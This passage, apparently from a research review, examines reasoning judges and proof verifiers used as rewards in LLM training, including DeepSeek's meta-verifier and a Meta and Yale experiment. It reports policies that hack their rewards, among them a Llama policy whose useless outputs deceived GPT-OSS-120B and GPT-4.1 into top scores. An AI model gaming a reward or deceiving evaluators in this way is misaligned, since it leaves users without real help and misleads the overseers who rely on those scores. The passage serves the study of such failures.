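Sun and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point about it. After DeCert training, their Llama judge's rationale took account of the change in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and the share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. The rationale evidently depends on the answers, but it might still be a well-informed description of a choice the judge makes in some other way. Sun and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this out.

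Yu and colleagues found two ways to strengthen the link in their puzzle solvers. Training on 64 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance on eight weak puzzles from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Adding causal importance to the reward also raised it, without lowering accuracy. A developer could try the same with a judge, without needing reference reasons. The developer would still have to reward correct verdicts, because a judge that bases every verdict on a count of bullet points has a rationale that fully determines its verdicts, even when they are wrong.

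## Verifiers of mathematical answers and proofs in large training runs

Mathematics suits reasoning judges best because a final answer is either right or wrong, and a proof either holds or has a gap that someone can point to. In 2025 two Chinese companies, ByteDance and DeepSeek, described mathematical judges they had built for training large models, which both call verifiers. ByteDance's verifier compares a final answer with a known correct one, while DeepSeek's reads a whole proof without a reference solution.

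### Comparing an answer with a reference

ByteDance presented two verifiers in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), its report on a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters. Seed-Verifier takes the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs YES, without reasoning first, if the two answers are equivalent. It sometimes gave different verdicts on the same pair of equal answers, such as 2^19 and 524288. Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. ByteDance trained it on the comparison as a task with a checkable result, alongside ordinary mathematics problems.

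On the training examples, Seed-Verifier was right more than 98% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier more than 99%. On 456 cases labelled by people, their accuracy was 82.7% and 99.3%, or about 79 errors and three errors. But ByteDance had picked those cases because Seed-Verifier couldn't handle them consistently. The test shows that reasoning fixes most of the older verifier's errors on such cases. It would probably not reveal new kinds of error in the reasoning verifier.

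ByteDance argues that a policy may exploit loopholes in a verifier that doesn't reason, and that detailed reasoning "makes such hacking more difficult". Its report doesn't measure reward hacking or compare policies trained with the two verifiers. The section on training data names the older Seed-Verifier as the one that checked science and mathematics answers during training, so it's unclear how much the reasoning verifier contributed to the finished model. The reasoning verifier also used a lot of computation.

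A verifier of this kind is only as accurate as its reference answers. To find wrong references, ByteDance had strong models solve each problem several times. If the models' answers agreed with each other but not with the reference, human experts checked the reference. ByteDance used this agreement only to choose which references to check, whereas ConsistRM turns such agreement directly into a training label.

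Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran a smaller version of the training comparison that ByteDance left out. They first checked answers with a rule-based program, which almost never accepts a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones because of how they were written. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning verifier then rechecked the rejected answers. A 7B policy trained with the program and an untuned verifier averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for training with the program alone.

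The team then fine-tuned the verifier for the task. It became more accurate on fixed sets of answers, accepting 62% of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49%, and making fewer mistakes among the answers it accepted. But it failed as a reward because the policy found worthless answers that it accepted. After about 450 steps the training reward jumped, while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o against the reference answers, fell steeply towards the end. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) primed policies to try such exploits. On hard problems, the policies succeeded against the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and against its untuned base model in one of three. They never succeeded on easy problems.

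A verifier that gives its verdict without reasoning remained reliable throughout a similar run. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives the policy more to manipulate, while ByteDance argues the opposite. Both could be right, since the verifiers Huang and colleagues used in training had at most three billion parameters and ByteDance's was presumably much larger. However, training curves have been published only for the smaller verifiers.

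A verifier with 99.3% accuracy may still be unsafe to train against, since systematic errors do more harm than random ones, as Wilson and colleagues found when they reversed rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, drew a similar conclusion from 58 studies of verifier errors. In one experiment they cite, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a policy's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the reward also went to wrong answers that contained one particular word, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward.

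### Scoring a proof without a solution

A correct final answer can come from bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read the whole proof. The verifier lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

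The team collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had a model write and revise proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs on the same scale. GRPO then trained the verifier with the reward

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided the output had the required format. A verifier that is torn evenly between 0 and 1 can expect a reward of 0.5 whichever of the three scores it gives, so it gains nothing by retreating to the middle. With a squared error, as in the scoring rule that Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used, the middle score would have earned it 0.75.

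As with the verdict-only rewards for preference judges, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 receives the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To close the gap, experts also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, asking whether the reported problems were real and whether they justified the score. The team used these marks to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and multiplied its mark into the reward:

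reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis.

A verifier that gives a correct score but invents a flaw now receives little or no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

That gain is hard to interpret, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the reward. We would expect some gain even if the verifier had only learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Expert grades of the analyses from before and after this training would have settled whether they had really improved, but the paper gives none. Score accuracy did not change, so the higher-rated analyses at least did not come with less accurate verdicts.

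### A prover that must assess itself

The policy in this system, the prover, writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof in the verifier's format. Shao and colleagues added the second part because their model, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

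The self-assessment score is high if the prover predicts the verifier's score and its analysis passes the meta-check. The table gives the total, calculated from the formula, for an analysis that passes in full.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score for it | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

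A prover that can't fix its proof gets a higher reward if it reports that the proof is flawed. This encourages it to look for errors before it finishes and to repair those it can. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw, the prover gets a reward of 1 for calling the proof correct and at most 0.76 for reporting the flaw.

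### Competition results and their graders

For the hardest problems, the model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs to fix the flaws it found, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 analyses. With this method, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

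Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grading of a model it helped train. The results are good evidence that training and search together produce correct mathematics. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence, because the verifier did the grading and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.

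DeepSeek's own experts also gave the model 61.9% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 57.7% when a model graded the same proofs, so the experts don't seem to have been especially generous. However, the grader was another DeepSeek model.

### Labels from flaws that can be checked

As the prover improves, its errors become subtler and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to learn from. Human scoring becomes slow, so Shao and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that runs the verifier n times on each proof, producing a scored analysis each time. If an analysis reports a problem, the system runs m meta-checks on it and counts the analysis as valid if most of them confirm the problem. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If the meta-checks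 confirm no problems in any analysis, the label is 1. Otherwise, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Unlike in majority voting, three reports of a flaw from 64 analyses can decide the label here, because each report points to a place in the proof that another run can examine. Checking a reported flaw is also easier than finding one.

To illustrate the effect of the settings with invented numbers, suppose n is 64 and k is 2. Each analysis of one flawed proof has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, which the checks then confirm. Each analysis of one correct proof has a 0.5% chance of reporting an imaginary flaw that passes the checks.

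| | Labelled flawed | Set aside | Labelled correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed proof | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| Correct proof | 4.1% | 23.3% | 72.6% |

With k = 1, the procedure would catch 96% of such flawed proofs but also label 27% of such correct ones as flawed. The paper doesn't give the values of n, m and k that the team used.

The procedure has no such protection against a flaw that every analysis misses. With no reported flaw to check, the system labels the proof correct. The verifier then trains on that label, and the prover earns full reward for similar proofs. When a flaw is missed this way, the method is no better than ConsistRM's self-agreement, because the label rests only on agreement among the analyses.

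In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human scoring entirely. The only evidence for their accuracy is a one-sentence statement that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments" in quality checks. The paper gives no error rate, either overall or for the proofs labelled 1, where one would expect most of the undetected errors to be. The competition results suggest that the labels were good enough to train on.

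### Flaws that every analysis misses

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats this limit mathematically. Its central assumption is that the chance of accepting a wrong answer differs from case to case, and that some wrong answers pass nearly every time. In the simplest version, correct proofs always pass and a share b of the wrong ones always pass too. If a share p of all proofs is correct, then even with unlimited analyses the share of accepted proofs that are correct can't exceed

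p / (p + (1 − p) × b).

With b at 5%, the limit is 95% when half the proofs are correct. When only one proof in twenty is correct, as may happen on very hard problems, the limit falls to 51%, regardless of the number of analyses.

The share b probably grows with training. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 models that wrote answers. The verifiers reliably recognised correct answers, whichever model wrote them, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models, whose mistakes are less obvious than a self-contradiction.

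In September 2026, NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) described a prover trained with DeepSeek's reward design, without its self-assessment part. Official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system accepts a proof only if two specially trained models, judging it eight times each, give it full marks every time. It accepted proofs for four problems, and all four received full credit. On the other two, it searched until time ran out, and the submitted proofs earned one point each.

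The system estimated its own total at about 32 points. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave roughly the same figure, and both scored the same two problems too high. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot of model-based verification.

They also tested acceptance rules on 300 hard practice proofs, taking the jury's marks as the truth.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
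|---|---:|---:|
| Original model, 8 of 8 judgments | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Two trained models, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Two trained models, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two trained models, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three models, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Requiring unanimity keeps out nearly all wrong proofs but also rejects four in five correct ones. That is tolerable during a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be selected later. The jury gave one of the 25 accepted proofs a zero, although all 24 judgments by the three models had given it full marks. The proof relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a simple counterexample refutes its result. DeepSeek's procedure would have labelled such a proof correct.

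A different verifier can sometimes catch errors that repeated runs of the same one miss. One of NVIDIA's two trained models accepted eight wrong proofs when used alone, and the other rejected six of them. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three ordinary verification procedures repeatedly passed certain invalid proofs, while one that strictly examined every step found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and approved eight of the eleven valid ones. The missed errors therefore come partly from the checking method, so a developer who wants reliable labels should vary the method before adding more runs.

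Verifiers miss more errors outside competition mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 university-level proofs, favouring those on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed. Experts then marked the errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model overall, rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but its analysis agreed with the experts' on only 55.8%. For the rest of the invalid proofs it rejected, its reasons were wrong or incomplete.

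Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier compares the verifier's analysis of each proof with an expert's, so it can penalise the verifier for missing flaws as well as for inventing them. The meta-verifier's marks agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. This method requires an expert to analyse every training proof, which DeepSeek's automatic labels were meant to avoid.

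In *QED* (2026), a verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs for research problems, and specialists in each field accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but with only 17 accepted proofs, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 16%.

### Proof rewards over a whole training run

None of the teams that trained provers on informal proofs reports a collapse like the one Huang and colleagues saw with final answers. As the training reward for NVIDIA's prover rose, so did the marks GPT-5.5 gave the prover on separate problems.

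Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) give the most independent test in *QED-Nano*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter prover against a 20-billion-parameter judge that followed a marking scheme for each problem, with points for intermediate steps and deductions for known mistakes. Reinforcement learning raised the prover's accuracy on olympiad problems with known final answers from 57.5% to 67.5%. A judge's preferences can't explain that gain, because the answers can be checked against the known ones. On IMO-ProofBench, where a model marks the proofs, the score rose only from 39.5% to 40.0%, though it rose by more than 11 points on a second set of proofs.

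The team also had an experienced evaluator check the marks Gemini 3 Pro had given to a sample of proofs. The evaluator found no clear reward hacking and one large disagreement, over a long calculation with an algebraic error. This supports the published scores, but Gemini graded the tests and was not the judge in training, so the check would not have caught every weakness of the training reward.

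A policy can exploit the reward even when a program checks formal proofs line by line. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of training proofs that passed jumped at around step 80 because the policy had found gaps in the checks surrounding the proof. The developers repaired the reward and resumed training from the same step, after which the share of valid proofs rose. They could repair it because the gaps, once found, were definite errors in a program.

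### What essays and advice lack

The results in mathematics depend on sources of truth outside the judge. ByteDance's verifier had reference answers. DeepSeek's verifier started from expert scores that other experts could have reproduced by reading the same proof. Its automatic labels relied on flaws at specific places in the proof, where a second reader can check them. Proofs are also convenient to judge because a proof is correct if nothing is wrong with it.

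An essay without errors can still be dull. If a judge calls the opening paragraph weak, neither a second model nor a second expert can settle whether the judge is right. A meta-verifier for essays would therefore be closer to a second opinion than to a check. ByteDance also treated such tasks separately, training a pairwise judge on human preferences for creative writing, translation and similar tasks, without references or located flaws.

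Advice falls in between, because some of its requirements are matters of fact. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical questions, using a judge to decide which criteria on a list each answer met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answer quality on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, quality was still rising at the last checkpoint. A better judge appears to delay the decline even without a reference answer, but the run was too short to show whether it prevents it.

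## Policies trained against reasoning judges: the Meta and Yale experiment

In a study published in March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that reasons is harder for a policy to exploit than one that doesn't. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge in the experiment on medical questions. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

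It does, according to the gold judge's scores. But when the team read one high-scoring policy's outputs, they found it had learned to deceive the gold judge too.

### Training small judges to copy a large one

Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score answers in Tulu 3, a public collection of preference data. The model received a user's instruction and one answer, and scored the answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. The researchers then used these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

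The non-reasoning judges learned by imitation to output only the number. The reasoning judges first imitated the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written before each score, on about 164,000 examples. They were then trained with GRPO to match the score, using the reward rule described earlier (1 minus the squared error divided by 81). This rule rewards agreement with the gold judge even when the gold judge is wrong. If GPT-OSS-120B gives a worthless answer a 9, a small judge that also gives it a 9 earns the full reward of 1, while one that gives it a 1 earns only 0.21.

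To measure how well the judges had learned, the team compared their scores with the gold judge's on answers they had not trained on. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The paper scales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100. Training raised the non-reasoning 14B judge from 41.7 to 87.8, so its disagreement with the gold judge fell to about 12% of the chance level. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 at 4B and 89.3 at 8B. Based on these scores, a developer would have had little reason to use the extra compute that reasoning requires.

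The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all of which could already follow instructions. Each training run used GRPO with scores from one small judge. At intervals, both that judge and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policy's answers to a separate set of test prompts. If a policy learns something that only the training judge rewards, the two scores diverge.

### Non-reasoning judges: a falling gold score

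Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The gold judge's scores for these policies rose at first and then fell, and by the end of training every one of these policies showed severe reward hacking, regardless of judge size. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later. Gao and colleagues had found the same benefit from size in scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

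The shape of the curve reveals something about the judges' errors. Gao and colleagues worked out what would happen if a judge's score were the gold score plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, then

expected gold score = judge's score × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the gold score and N is the variance of the noise. If N is a third of V, each extra point from the judge is worth 0.75 gold points on average. The policy then gains less than its reward suggests, but it never gets worse. A gold score that falls while the reward rises therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that the policy can find and repeat.

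Developers often try to prevent reward hacking with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14B non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy. All the runs ended in similar reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty did no more than stopping training early. Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when the gold score has peaked, which the training reward doesn't show.

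Also, once every answer in a group gets a 9, nothing in the training pushes the policy away from the behaviour that earned those scores.

### Reasoning judges: a gold score that kept rising

Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum training reward, but this time the gold score kept rising along with the training reward. The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested to Liu and colleagues that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

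The researchers read about 100 outputs from the Llama policy that had trained against the 4B reasoning judge. The policy had learned to deceive a judge into giving high scores to outputs that didn't do what the user asked, and it did this consistently throughout these examples.

Liu and colleagues had seen deceptive outputs in a preliminary study, so they prompted the gold judge to look for them and treat them as very poor answers. After finding the Llama policy's strategy, they changed the prompt's wording and structure, described the specific pattern, and added rules to the part of the prompt that the model should give the most weight. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still failed to detect the strategy. In one published judgment, it does the check that the prompt asked for, wrongly states that the output contains nothing adversarial, and gives it a 9.

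The gold score can therefore rise even when the answers are useless to the person who asked. Someone who saw only the two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The rise in the gold score also depended on the size of the judge. The gold scores of policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge eventually fell, though they peaked higher and declined less than those of policies trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. The untrained 1.7B model often skipped its reasoning even when reasoning was turned on, so it may have been a poor candidate for a reasoning judge.

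The late jump also matters for how long developers test their judges. The two teams that trained judges on human reasons ran their policies for 90 and 100 steps. *EnGRICH* (2026), a later method that trains judges with human critiques, also uses 100. A step can represent different amounts of training in different experiments, but this experiment would have shown nothing unusual if it had stopped at 100.

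### A small model near the top of Arena-Hard

Liu and colleagues then tested the Llama policy on the second version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. The test used a different source of prompts from training and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared two answers instead of scoring one. Scores are win rates against a baseline model.

The team also trained a second Llama policy, using a pairwise judge built on Qwen3-8B. The table gives scores in per cent for both policies and a few other models. The scores include the benchmark's style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

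| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Nemotron-70B is NVIDIA's tuned version of a much larger Llama model from the same generation. An 8B model could hardly have become so much better at writing than Nemotron-70B, and the outputs show that it did not. On creative writing, both policies also scored higher than GPT-4.1, which was the judge.

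The pairwise policy also relied on deceptive outputs, and they were more effective. Without style control, it scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, the highest of the 30 models on each list. Style control lowered those scores by 8 and 11 points, but the policy still ranked second on both lists. Style control can adjust for an answer's length and heavy formatting, but it doesn't measure whether the answer does what the user wanted.

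The policies built on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting models explain the difference. GPT-4.1, the Arena-Hard judge, and GPT-OSS-120B also both come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the outputs would deceive another developer's judge. Arena-Hard can use Gemini-2.5 instead, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results are more reproducible.

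Even so, the result weakens a common safeguard, which is to test policies with evaluators that are independent of the reward models used in training. *EnGRICH* does this, but GPT-4.1 was also independent of the training judge here, and it was still deceived. *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards from the rankings of generative judges, evaluates its policies on Arena-Hard and two other open-ended chat benchmarks, and describes all three as common choices. Several gains reported earlier also come from Arena-Hard, including those of policies trained with RRM's labels and with judges that learned human reasons. There is no sign that those policies exploited the judge, and their training was much lighter. But a gain on the benchmark is weak evidence of better answers unless someone has also read a sample of them.

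### Copying the gold judge's reasoning

Unlike the non-reasoning judges, the reasoning judges reasoned before scoring and had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. To separate the effects of these differences, Liu and colleagues trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone. These judges still reasoned before scoring, but they learned only from the gold judge's scores, not from its reasoning.

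These judges agreed with the gold judge almost as well, at 85.1 and 86.0, but the policies trained against them earned high scores from the training judge and poor ones from the gold judge, much like policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Reasoning alone therefore didn't keep the gold score rising.

The smaller judges may have lacked good criteria, so the team tested a less compute-intensive way to supply them. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the non-reasoning 14B judge received it both during its own training and when it was used to train policies. The rubrics raised the untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the trained judge's from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still hacked the trained judge. One likely weakness is that the gold judge wrote each rubric from the instruction alone, without seeing any answers, so the rubric wasn't designed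 around the exploits that policies later found.

The table brings together the judges that scored single answers.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---:|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Hacked in a similar way |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacked in a similar way |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacked in a similar way |
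| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on fixed answers barely predicts the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges whose agreement differed by a tenth of a point had opposite results. Judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning apparently continue to resemble it on the unusual answers a policy learns to write, unlike judges that copied only its scores.

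The reasoning judge also needed targeted training. When the team used Qwen3-4B as the judge without fine-tuning it, its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores rose only modestly.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to distrust agreement. It argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the quality in question, and change it after a small edit that does. Measuring agreement doesn't test either requirement. Across five public sets of labels, simple scorers that looked only at an answer's surface form reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark. Two judges can therefore agree often because they respond to the same surface features.

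### More reasoning, and more to imitate

GPT-OSS-120B has three settings for how much it reasons. The main experiment used the highest, and Liu and colleagues repeated the 8B judge's training with reasoning from the other two.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

The gains in agreement get smaller as the reasoning gets longer. Going from low to medium added about 157 tokens and 6.1 points, while going from medium to high added about 781 tokens and 3.3 points.

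The judge's effort level had a clearer effect in policy training. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards fastest, but they also showed the worst reward hacking when scored by the gold judge. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were worse than those trained with the high-effort judge.

This is the most direct evidence that a judge's reasoning effort affects the policy it trains. To make the comparison fairer, the team kept only examples on which the gold judge made the same decision as at high effort, so the lower-effort judges weren't trained on worse labels. That left 165,000 examples for the medium-effort judge and about a quarter fewer, 125,000, for the low-effort one.

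A more important problem is that the settings changed two things at once. A judge trained on longer reasoning produces more reasoning when it scores an answer, but it also had more of the gold judge's reasoning to imitate during training. The imitation may matter more than the length, since the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone also reasoned and still failed. Cutting the high-effort judge's reasoning short during policy training would help separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such run.

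Here, "better" means ranked higher by the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which gave top scores to outputs that deceived it. More reasoning made the small judge a closer substitute for the gold judge, but it is unknown whether the extra reasoning also made the policies more useful.

### A different result on creative writing

In the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, verdict-only judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges did. The study's gold judge doesn't write any reasoning for the reasoning judges to copy, so they learned from rewards for the verdict, like the judges that failed in the Meta and Yale ablation. The apparent conflict with the Meta and Yale result may therefore come from how the reasoning judges were trained.

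Raychev and colleagues tried imitation on one 4B judge, using reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B rather than from their gold judge. Imitation raised accuracy from 60.0% to only 64.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. The benefit in the Meta and Yale experiment evidently depends on which model's reasoning the judge imitates.

Non-reasoning judges did much better in the creative-writing study than in the Meta and Yale one. By the gold judge's ratings, policies trained with verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between their best point and the end of training, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. By the Elo formula, a policy's best version would beat its final version about 59% of the time in the verdict-only group and 68% in the reasoning group. Neither group collapsed, but the runs lasted about 460 steps and may have ended before the worst of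 the hacking. They also used a different algorithm, online direct preference optimisation, which learns from newly generated pairs of answers and keeps the policy close to a reference model.

The study also gives a second example in which higher agreement with the gold judge did not produce a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs, and the version saved after 300 steps agreed on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. A developer who always picks the version with the highest agreement may therefore end up with a worse policy.

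The bigger policies also peaked sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at around step 320 for a 4B policy and around step 130 for an 8B policy. This comes from only one run of each, but it suggests that a judge that is safe for a small policy may not be safe for a larger one.

A high gold rating could also hide a loss of variety. In one setting, Raychev and colleagues examined a policy trained with a verdict-only judge. At the policy's highest-rated point, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of them begin alike.

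### What the reasoning costs

A non-reasoning judge outputs a single digit for each answer, while the high-effort judge first writes an average of 982 tokens. Judging a group of eight answers therefore takes roughly 7,900 tokens at high effort, 1,600 at medium and 350 at low each time the prompt is used in training.

Pairwise judging adds much more. In the pairwise version of the experiment, each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the others in its group:

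reward = comparisons won / (group size − 1).

Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues did no larger pairwise experiments. The fine-tuned pairwise judges agreed with the gold judge's labels on 90.0% of pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Policy training with these judges repeated the main result. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well with the gold judge, while the one trained with the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking.

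The average win rate within a group also stays the same whether the policy improves or deteriorates, because each win for one answer is a loss for another. The team therefore had to track the policy's progress by comparing its answers with those of GPT-4o.

In *Tournament-GRPO*'s (2026) experiments on long-form writing, comparing every pair of answers took 28 judge calls per prompt and 88.6 hours of training. The paper's own method, which shows the judge several answers at once and keeps the best for the next round, took 21 calls and 67.8 hours. It scored 52.3, compared with 46.3 for comparing every pair and 39.0 for scoring answers separately. *IRPM* (2026) instead trains a pointwise judge on pairwise preference data, so that policy training needs only one judgment per answer.

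Neither saving addresses deception. In the Meta and Yale experiment, policies trained against both kinds of judge learned to deceive, and on Arena-Hard the policy trained against the pairwise judge, which uses more compute, did so more successfully.

### Which judge failed

The experiment can be read as a partial success for reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential, and that supervising the steps of a judgment may matter more than supervising its outcome. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) attributes the policies' good results only partly to adversarial outputs. The gold score also rose for the two Qwen policies, perhaps partly because their answers improved.

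The gold score can't show the full extent of reward hacking. During training, the small judge was rewarded for agreeing with GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, even where GPT-OSS-120B was wrong, so it would tend to inherit that model's errors. A policy that exploits an inherited error scores well with both judges. The experiment records reward hacking only when a policy exploits a weakness peculiar to the small judge and so scores well with that judge alone. The Llama policy was also hacking its reward, by any ordinary meaning of the term, but the gold score didn't register it.

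On another reading, the reasoning judges did what they had been trained to do, and the fault lay with the gold standard, GPT-OSS-120B. A perfect copy of that model would have given the deceptive outputs the same high scores. In that case, the experiment shows that a judge with 4 billion parameters can reproduce the scores of a model about thirty times its size, even on strange outputs that neither had seen during the judge's training. This would be valuable if the large model were reliable. If this reading is right, a policy trained directly against GPT-OSS-120B should learn similar tricks, but the paper reports no such run.

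The second reading seems to fit the ablations better. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning kept the small judge's scores close to the gold judge's, and there is no evidence that it made the small judge better at recognising a useful answer. More reasoning and closer imitation should help if the small judge is at fault. But if the gold judge is at fault, closer imitation copies more of its mistakes, and the developer has to improve the gold judge instead.

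Using a larger gold judge may not prevent this deception, since the policy deceived GPT-OSS-120B, which has more than eight times as many parameters as the largest judge under test. Other teams also choose a gold standard that is more capable than the judge they are testing. For this reason, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8B reward model as the gold standard for its smaller policies and switched to GPT-4.1 Nano for larger ones. Developers also use GPT-OSS-120B as a direct source of rewards. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a judge to enforce content policies, uses it to grade the quality of that judge's reasoning and lists the model's stylistic and content biases as a limitation of the work.

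Using people as the gold standard would avoid these blind spots, but imitation worked because the judge could train on hundreds of thousands of records of how each score was reached, and people don't leave such records. The nearest equivalent is the short comments that some annotators write. It is an open question whether a judge trained on those comments would keep tracking human opinion over 1,000 steps of policy training.

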